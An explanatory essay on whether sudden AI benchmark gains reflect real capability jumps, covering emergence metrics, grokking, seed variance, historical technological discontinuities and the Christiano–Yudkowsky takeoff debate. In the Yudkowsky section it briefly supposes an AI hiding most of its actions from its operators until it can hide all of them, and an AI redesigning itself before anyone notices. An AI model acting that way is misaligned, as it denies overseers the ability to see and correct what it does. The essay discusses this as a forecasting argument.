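A fixed list becomes more useful each time someone runs a new model on it. Suppose four successive models, released at equal intervals, solve 2, 5, 8 and 11 problems on a list of 68. Each new proof might astonish specialists in its field, but the total rises by three each time, so the trend predicts 14 for the next model. If that model solved 35, it would be 21 problems above the trend. That is seven releases' worth of progress, which would make it a good candidate for a level jump. This calculation doesn't depend on how surprising anyone finds a particular proof, but it works only if the conditions stay the same, which is difficult in practice.

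Published solutions can leak into later models' training data. Epoch AI proposes to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. It had not needed to do this by late October, because none of the models it had tested had training data from after June. But the first problems solved are probably among the easiest, so dropping them leaves a harder set. Without the 17 solved so far, 51 problems remain, and Astra scores zero on those. New questions, like those of First Proof, avoid the leak, but their difficulty may change from one batch to the next.

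A fixed budget of $300 also buys more reasoning if prices fall, so a later model's score may rise even if it makes no better use of each step. Epoch AI's first run showed how sensitive the scores are to price. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and removed one success, the disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405.

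Problem 1 was probably the oldest open question on Bloom's site. In 1931 Erdős, then 18, asked how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better. He conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that it can fall below any such fraction. This famous problem had been open for some 95 years, but it counts as a failure in the benchmark because its solution cost $105 too much.

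Requiring Lean proofs also makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. So a model's score could rise because it has become better at writing Lean, or because people have expanded the library. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, stress that an expert must also confirm that the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Benchmark designers can do much of this checking in advance. Bloom chose or reviewed the statements for his list himself, whereas OpenAI's repository for the August results records only a review by AI agents.

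Finally, 68 problems are too few to reveal moderate progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 3% to 6%, a tester would need about 750 problems for each model, more than all the open problems on Bloom's site in August. Giving both models the same problems could cut that number to a few hundred. But a rise from 2 solved problems to 20 would be clear even on a list of 68.

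## Whether sudden jumps in test scores reflect sudden changes in ability

A test score can jump while the ability it measures improves slowly, even when the problems stay the same. Since 2022, researchers have debated how often this happens, mostly by comparing language models of different sizes.

### The abilities that only larger models showed

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average surprisal of the actual next tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. As developers add computing power and parameters (the network's adjustable weights), the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law.

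*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected abilities that did not seem to improve smoothly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters.

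In the same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues wrote that performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts that they saw this as a safety problem because dangerous capabilities might appear in the same way.

Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which flat scores misled GPT-3's developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the suggested changes.

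However, the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. In one study, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those with around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same ability from smaller models with a different architecture. The first study therefore showed only that its smaller models lacked the ability when trained in one way, not that small models can't have it.

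### Two measures of a sudden rise

Wei and colleagues took many of their examples from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Its creators proposed two numbers for describing how scores change with model size, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates both. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. A step is the difference between one model's score and the next larger model's. Then

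linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One huge step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a sudden rise produces low linearity and high breakthroughness. The scores in this table are invented.

| Series | Scores, from smallest model to largest | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 5 | 5 |
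| Sudden | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 52 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Sudden, with three more models | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 19, 30, 41, 52 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

In the sudden series, the steps are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 44, for a total rise of 50. The squares of these steps have a mean of 389.2, whose square root is about 19.7, and a median of 4, whose square root is 2. Dividing the total rise by the first root gives about 2.5, and dividing it by the second gives 25.

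The last row describes the same rise with three more models, sized between the last two, and breakthroughness falls from 25 to about 6. A high value can therefore result simply from not testing the sizes in between. The measure also ignores how large the rise is. Dividing every score in the sudden series by ten leaves breakthroughness at 25, although the final leap is then from 0.8 to 5.2 points, which few people would call a breakthrough.

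### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a leap

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the leaps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer needs L correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if the whole answer is right, which happens with probability

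pᴸ

For an answer of ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a problem that takes ten steps, a model can go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding while its reliability on each step rises by 19 percentage points. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such problems, it would score zero about 91% of the time and appear to have no ability.

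Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.45, then 0.49, then 0.51 as it grows, its grade on that question stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the model's probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. But the score on the whole test jumps only if many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model size.

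Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by giving GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. The apparent leaps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, which counts only fully correct answers.

They then looked at BIG-bench as a whole, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grading. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, those jumps disappeared too.

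"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made an ability appear to emerge suddenly. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to arrive all at once.

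The image experiment is convincing evidence that the choice of score alone can create a leap. The GPT-3 experiment is weaker because only four models were available, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. None had 13 billion, the size at which Wei and colleagues had reported the leap, and four widely spaced points can make almost any trend look smooth. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues add that chance alone could produce some apparent leaps, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000. Their point still holds with the smaller number, and this is another case of successes being reported without the total number of attempts.

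Their formula also limits how sharply scores can rise under this kind of scoring. They suppose, for illustration, that the loss per token is (N/c)ᵅ, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting every token right in an answer of L tokens is then exp(−L(N/c)ᵅ). For that chance to rise from 10% to 90%, L(N/c)ᵅ must shrink by a factor of about 22, whatever the value of L. If α is −0.5, the model must become about 480 times larger, which is nearly the full size range of the GPT-3 models they tested.

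In this formula, longer answers shift the rise to larger models but don't make it steeper on the logarithmic scale researchers normally use for model size. For the score to rise from 10% to 90% when model size doubles, α would have to be about −4.5. If the loss per token falls much more slowly than that, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the leap, so something else must have changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of metric had produced some of the reported emergent abilities, but they didn't claim that emergent abilities never occur.

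### The replies

Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use. A proof with one fatal gap is equally useless, as is an attempt to break into a computer that fails at the last step. If capability means what a system can do, a model whose score on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 90% has become much more capable at that task, even if its accuracy on each step improved gradually.

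He also thought a smooth substitute measure would be valuable if it predicted the sharp one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when.

The formula pᴸ shows why prediction is hard even if the objection is right. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right with probability 0.95, give or take 0.03. The forecast then runs from 43% to 82% for a ten-step task, and from 0.02% to 13% for a 100-step task. Because a small error in the estimate for each step becomes a large one for the whole task, a forecaster can understand the trend well and still find the result surprising.

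Some jumps remain when researchers use finer measures. Wei points to a test of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where even the loss curve bends sharply at one model size, and to tasks whose scores still jump under metrics that give partial credit. On other tasks, performance gets worse as models grow and then suddenly improves, a pattern that better scoring of each step is unlikely to turn into a steady rise.

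Another reply is that the horizontal axis, parameter count, is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher, but took about as much computing power to train. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities instead as those a model has only once its training loss falls below some threshold. This definition lets researchers compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly.

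Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work, count Du's work among several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right, although nobody has sorted the original list of more than a hundred claimed abilities into real and apparent ones. Their conclusion also means that a jump in an exact-match score alone is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

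### Gradual growth inside the network

If the jump still appears when the test is scored on a continuous scale, researchers can look for gradual change inside the network. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They then work out how the finished model performs the task and measure how much of that mechanism was present at each earlier checkpoint. Barez and colleagues call such a measurement a progress measure.

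The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in small networks that learn modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A network soon memorises the answers to all its training questions, but does little better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new questions rises steeply.

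Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that such a network had learned. It treats numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric identities, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They found that this mechanism had been growing throughout the long period without visible progress. Accuracy on new questions rose when the mechanism was complete, and the network then lost the components it had used for memorising. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. This led them to predict, correctly, that a network could lose the general solution after learning it.

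Grokking differs from the jumps that all-or-nothing scoring produces because the loss on new questions, a continuous measure, also stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. The behaviour changes suddenly, even though its cause builds up slowly. A sudden improvement in behavioural tests therefore reflects a sudden gain in capability, but it doesn't mean that nothing was changing beforehand.

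In language models, researchers have studied induction heads most closely. These are attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. After "A B C A B", for example, it makes C a more likely prediction. Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a long context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In the models they studied, this gain increased abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads also formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

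To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson's team changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. One-layer models, which normally never learn to use context in this way, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence of causation than the timing alone.

A sudden change in overall performance can come from gradual changes in a model's components. In controlled experiments, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and that their combined effect produces the sharp improvement. Conversely, Eric Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network learns many separate skills, each rather suddenly, and that the total loss falls smoothly because it learns them at different times. Sudden gains in particular abilities are therefore compatible with a smooth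 overall trend.

This evidence comes mostly from small models. Barez and colleagues warn that grokking experiments differ from large language model training in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and other settings, and that no one has shown that the quantitative results carry over.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most comparisons of model sizes use a single training run for each size. But each run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and runs with different seeds can turn out differently. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs of the public Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

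In one task, a model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between training runs. When a model learned the task, the probability it assigned to the right answer rose abruptly between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this rise.

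The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already use the right information but had not yet learned to attend to it.

A second experiment suggests why such learning is abrupt. The researchers trained small networks on strings of 16 bits, where each output bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third can still make the total odd or even. There are 560 possible sets of three, and a network gets no better at predicting an output bit until it attends to the right set. The loss stayed flat for long periods, dropping each time the network learned another output bit. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards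 the correct inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

Chance differences between training runs can make a gradual trend look like a leap. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. Averaged over many runs, ability rises steadily with size. But a company that trains one model of each size has a 36% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) of seeing two complete failures followed by a success. It would probably report an emergent ability, and it couldn't tell from its data that the underlying trend was gradual.

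It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single questions on models hundreds of times smaller than the largest GPT-3, and tests with many questions may average out some of the luck. According to Barez's team, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, though some runs differ substantially.

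Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to find a transition in a far smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Several of their statistics changed together when the model began to produce real words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence of a sudden change in the network. One of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, has the same flaw as exact match, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

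### Attempts to predict emergence

Charlie Snell and colleagues have found a way to predict some emergent abilities using fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models show an ability that would otherwise appear only in stronger ones, and with more examples, even weaker models show it. The researchers measure this shift in small models and fit a curve to it to predict how strong a model should need to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, the method can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

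*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) takes Snell's results to show that smaller models can have abilities that are present but inaccessible. That is probably right in some cases, and the ability then seemed to emerge partly because tests of smaller models failed to elicit it. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so success after training on thousands of examples doesn't show that the model had the ability before.

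A factor of four is useful but modest. The jump on Word in Context came between two PaLM models that differed about tenfold in training computation, a gap too large for this method.

Erik Jones and colleagues forecast how often an existing model will do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They take a small sample of requests and estimate how likely each one is to produce the behavior. The highest probability in the sample grows predictably with the number of requests, so they can estimate what it would be for up to a thousand times as many. A developer who used this method would be less surprised by what a model does after release, when millions of people have tried it, but wouldn't learn from it what the next model will be able to do.

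Methods for predicting jumps from changes inside the network are less developed. In several studies, a mechanism formed before the corresponding behaviour improved, which in principle gives developers time to notice. But in nearly all of them, researchers studied the finished model first and then went back through its checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say such signals need testing on transitions that haven't happened yet. Until someone does that, gradual internal changes will be more useful for explaining a jump afterwards than for predicting it.

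### Emergent abilities and surprising behaviour

The 2022 definition leaves open how to tell an emergent ability from behaviour that merely surprised somebody. Part of the difficulty is that "emergent" has more than one meaning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two. In the broader sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because engineers design only its structure and training method. In the narrower sense, emergent abilities are those that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

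Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends something like the broader use of "emergent". He argues that a network's abilities arise from many simple parts working together and do not reduce to the behaviour of any one part, and that people who argue about metrics miss this. He may be right, but an ability that has improved slowly for ten years is also emergent in his sense, so the word does not help us decide whether capability has jumped.

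The narrower use of "emergence" is more helpful if it is stated precisely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats emergence as a claim about a sequence of models and a stated measurement. A single event can surprise an observer, but showing that an ability is emergent requires results from several models of different sizes, with comparable training and prompts, enough questions to detect a low success rate, and preferably several runs of each size.

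An event can be surprising, or involve an ability that smaller models lacked, without being both. Krenn's program surprised him by finding a state with ten dimensions, but no series of smaller programs had failed before it. A forecaster who successfully used Snell's method would not be surprised by a new ability, even though smaller models lacked it without fine-tuning.

An emergent ability also differs from a transition, because Wei and colleagues compared models by size, and a transition happens over time. If developers increase model size in small steps, an ability that depends sharply on size will still appear suddenly. If a developer increases computing power a hundredfold at once, as DeepMind roughly did with some of AlphaGo's hardware, even an ability that grows smoothly with scale will jump. To find out whether the field's overall progress has changed pace, we have to look at trends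 across model releases.

Without trials on models weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro, nobody can say whether the ability to disprove the unit-distance conjecture is emergent. Counting proofs in such trials would also give only an all-or-nothing score. A finer score, suggested by Gowers's hints, is the length in bits of the shortest hint each model needs to complete the proof. If five successive models needed 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0 bits, the unaided proof would be the result of steady improvement, whereas 12, 12, 11, 11 and 0 would mean that ability on that problem jumped with the last model. Nobody appears to have measured this.

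## How often technologies have jumped, and the case for and against AI doing so

Trends across model releases can reveal a transition, but how readily to believe in one depends on how often technologies jump. That frequency gives a starting probability for the Bayesian calculation. Between about 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how common jumps have been, using historical records on subjects ranging from ship sizes to superconductors.

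### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, some by offering a bounty, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each suggestion it investigated, the group chose a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and looked for historical figures. It then extended the earlier trend to the date of each new record and calculated the record's discontinuity size, which is how far the record exceeded the trend, measured in years of earlier progress.

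Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year, so the trend predicts 102 for next year. If a new invention takes it to 130 instead, the excess is 28, or 14 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the metric had been growing by 2% a year, the same jump would be worth about 12 years, because exponential growth would have covered the distance sooner.

The assumed shape of the trend can matter far more than that. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts assumed exponential growth and calculated a jump of about 7,000 years. A straight line through the same rounded figures gives about three million.

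AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new record lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, though its summary counts 38. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for that to be remarkable. The sizes in this table come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020).

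| Event | Year | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
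| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

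The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When an aeroplane had the range to cross without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

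Ballistic missiles were even less likely to arrive gradually. They coast for most of their flight, so they must start fast to go far. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, when the previous record was 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean at that time was therefore bound to break the trend.

The superconductor case is the most relevant to unforeseen solutions. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. Both the material and the result astonished physicists, and the discovery won a Nobel Prize. But it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and AI Impacts did not count it as a robust jump. The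 clear jump came a year later, when a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then began rising by 5.7.

So one discovery upset the theory and another clearly broke the trend, although anyone who took the first as a sign of faster progress would have been right. This is one case, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight.

Grace doesn't count how many of the ten jumps people had anticipated. She thinks someone who tracked rocket speeds could have forecast the missile jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and had to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. There was less warning of nuclear weapons, since scientists seem not to have understood that they were possible until it was already worth a huge effort to build them.

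### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten jumps involved speed across the Atlantic, where a technology's speed counted only once its range passed a threshold. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. But they also depended on a newly discovered physical phenomenon and a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Other jumps happened because somebody wanted something unusual. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about 1 mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its cargo holds were never full. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel likewise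 seems to have built it mainly because he thought it was a good idea.

Grace's broader comparison includes the jumps that weren't robust. Metrics that described one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and all the others averaged 0.7. The six metrics closest to what a product was for had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. These samples are small, but they suggest that jumps are more common in qualities that few people are trying to improve. That is a reason for caution with unforeseen solutions, which often involve an ability nobody had been measuring or training for. The system may have made a real jump at that narrow task without becoming much better at anything else.

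Jumps often coincided with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come, though she says this needs checking. Part of the pattern probably comes from the method. AI Impacts kept using the old rate until it had seen two jumps in a row, so the first records after a change in rate could easily register as jumps.

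### From the history to a prior

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year, or one every thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average, and 14% of total progress.

AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound because it looked for cases that seemed abrupt rather than drawing a random sample of technologies. The group wanted to know how easy jumps are to find and when they happen. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had previously thought.

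The results also depend on judgement. Researchers chose the period over which to measure each trend, and usually assumed that the trend was linear or exponential. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. If researchers had expected that curve to continue, all 11 jumps in the navy's tonnage figures would have disappeared, and the Great Eastern's lead would have shrunk from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

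Sparse records can also create apparent jumps. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. Two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 each appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead, but AI Impacts thinks it may not know about the machines in between. The trend before the Pyramid of Djoser is hardly better established, since it consists of a rise in height from 5 metres to 13 over some seven thousand years. Grace expects further checking to lead to no more than about three additions to or removals from the list of ten.

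Calendar years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in AI. If a metric doubles every year, a ten-year jump means a 1,024-fold improvement, and a century-long jump means a factor of about 10³⁰. A new system could be far above the trend and still not count as a ten-year jump. AI Impacts examined two AI metrics and found no jump of ten years in either. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. But that comparison used only two years of earlier results, which is too short a trend to provide strong evidence against a jump.

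A prior of a few percent seems reasonable for a jump in any one new record on a metric chosen in advance. The 1.4% is probably too high for an arbitrary technology, but it leaves out smaller jumps that would still matter in AI. The 5% in the earlier examples is therefore somewhat high but not unreasonable. The chance of finding a jump is much higher when searching across many records. At 1.4% each, fifty independent new records would include at least one large jump about half the time, so an observer who scans dozens of benchmarks for the most abrupt rise shouldn't be too impressed to find one.

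### Christiano's case for a slightly worse version first

Historical rates apply to AI only if AI is like other technologies. The best-known debate about this is between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In September 2021, they debated Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, after Yudkowsky had commented on it passage by passage. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky had a similar debate in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

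Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would be valuable, so people would use it, and it would change the world almost as much. A huge gain from one system to the next would require everyone to have missed the useful versions in between. He thinks this is unlikely because many people are trying to build useful AI.

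He expects progress to be fast. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. He thinks AI will have enormous effects before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that people will see those effects coming.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with biologically similar brains. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for the ability to build things like power stations. A process can improve smoothly at whatever it selects for while other qualities change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily.

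AI Impacts' figures give this principle some support, since jumps were rarer in metrics close to a product's purpose. Nuclear weapons represented a jump of thousands of years of progress in explosive power by weight, but on the group's weak evidence they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same total power. Christiano could point to cost as the steadier measure, but someone tracking only cost would have missed that one aeroplane could now destroy a city.

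### Yudkowsky's case that smooth measures miss the moment

Yudkowsky accepts that there will nearly always be a precursor. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical, but it produced much less power than a critical pile could. He thinks people can always look back at a development and find some quantity that changed continuously, but that this does very little to help them predict when the development's effects will arrive.

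He mainly objects to the assumption that similar technology produces similar results. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability, and a system with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. That example partly reflects markets where one company takes most of the business, so it is better evidence about effects than about capability.

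The chimpanzee argument is about capability itself. Yudkowsky thinks human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Evolution did this with a fairly small number of genetic changes. He concludes that for some possible mind designs, a small change produces a large gain in generality. He thinks evolution's different aim doesn't rule this out, and he accuses Christiano of assuming smooth progress by default merely because the circumstances have changed.

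He also expects some abilities to be useless until they are nearly complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason not to act until it can hide everything, so its behaviour could change abruptly after a small gain in skill. Finally, an AI that can improve its own design might go through several generations before the rest of the world notices the first.

The evidence from evolution shows that modest changes to a brain can produce a large gain in generality, but not how likely AI developers are to come across such a change or whether they would find weaker versions first. Yudkowsky acknowledges an important difference between modern AI and the chimpanzee case. Systems such as GPT-3 gained breadth by learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, which evolution could not do.

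### Other reasons to expect a jump

In 2018 AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, would come with a jump. It found none of them convincing but left the question open. For most of the arguments, it described what evidence would strengthen them.

One argument for a jump is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so discovering it would deliver most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions cause jumps more often than its research suggested.

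Another argument for a jump is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. AI Impacts notes that such feedback loops are common but seldom run fast enough or far enough to dominate, and it wants a quantitative model showing that this one would. The loop could also be a smooth acceleration, with each step only slightly faster than the last, though it might look like a jump from outside. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of a jump more seriously in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI accelerates AI research, and they want AI companies to track this in a standard way.

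A less dramatic argument for a sudden jump is that a job requires many skills, and an AI can replace a person only once its weakest necessary skill is good enough. By the time an AI can replace human drivers, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when self-driving cars become common. AI Impacts answers that large jumps are rare even though one kind of process often replaces another, and that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them.

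The group's own historical work makes that answer look weaker. The transatlantic flight was exactly this kind of jump, since range was the weakest skill and speed had already advanced further. The missile was similar. In mathematics, a model might have known number theory well for some time but only now be able to keep a long argument free of errors. Its first correct proof might draw on far more knowledge than any earlier model's proof, though both abilities had grown gradually. Observers could have predicted this if they had measured the two skills separately.

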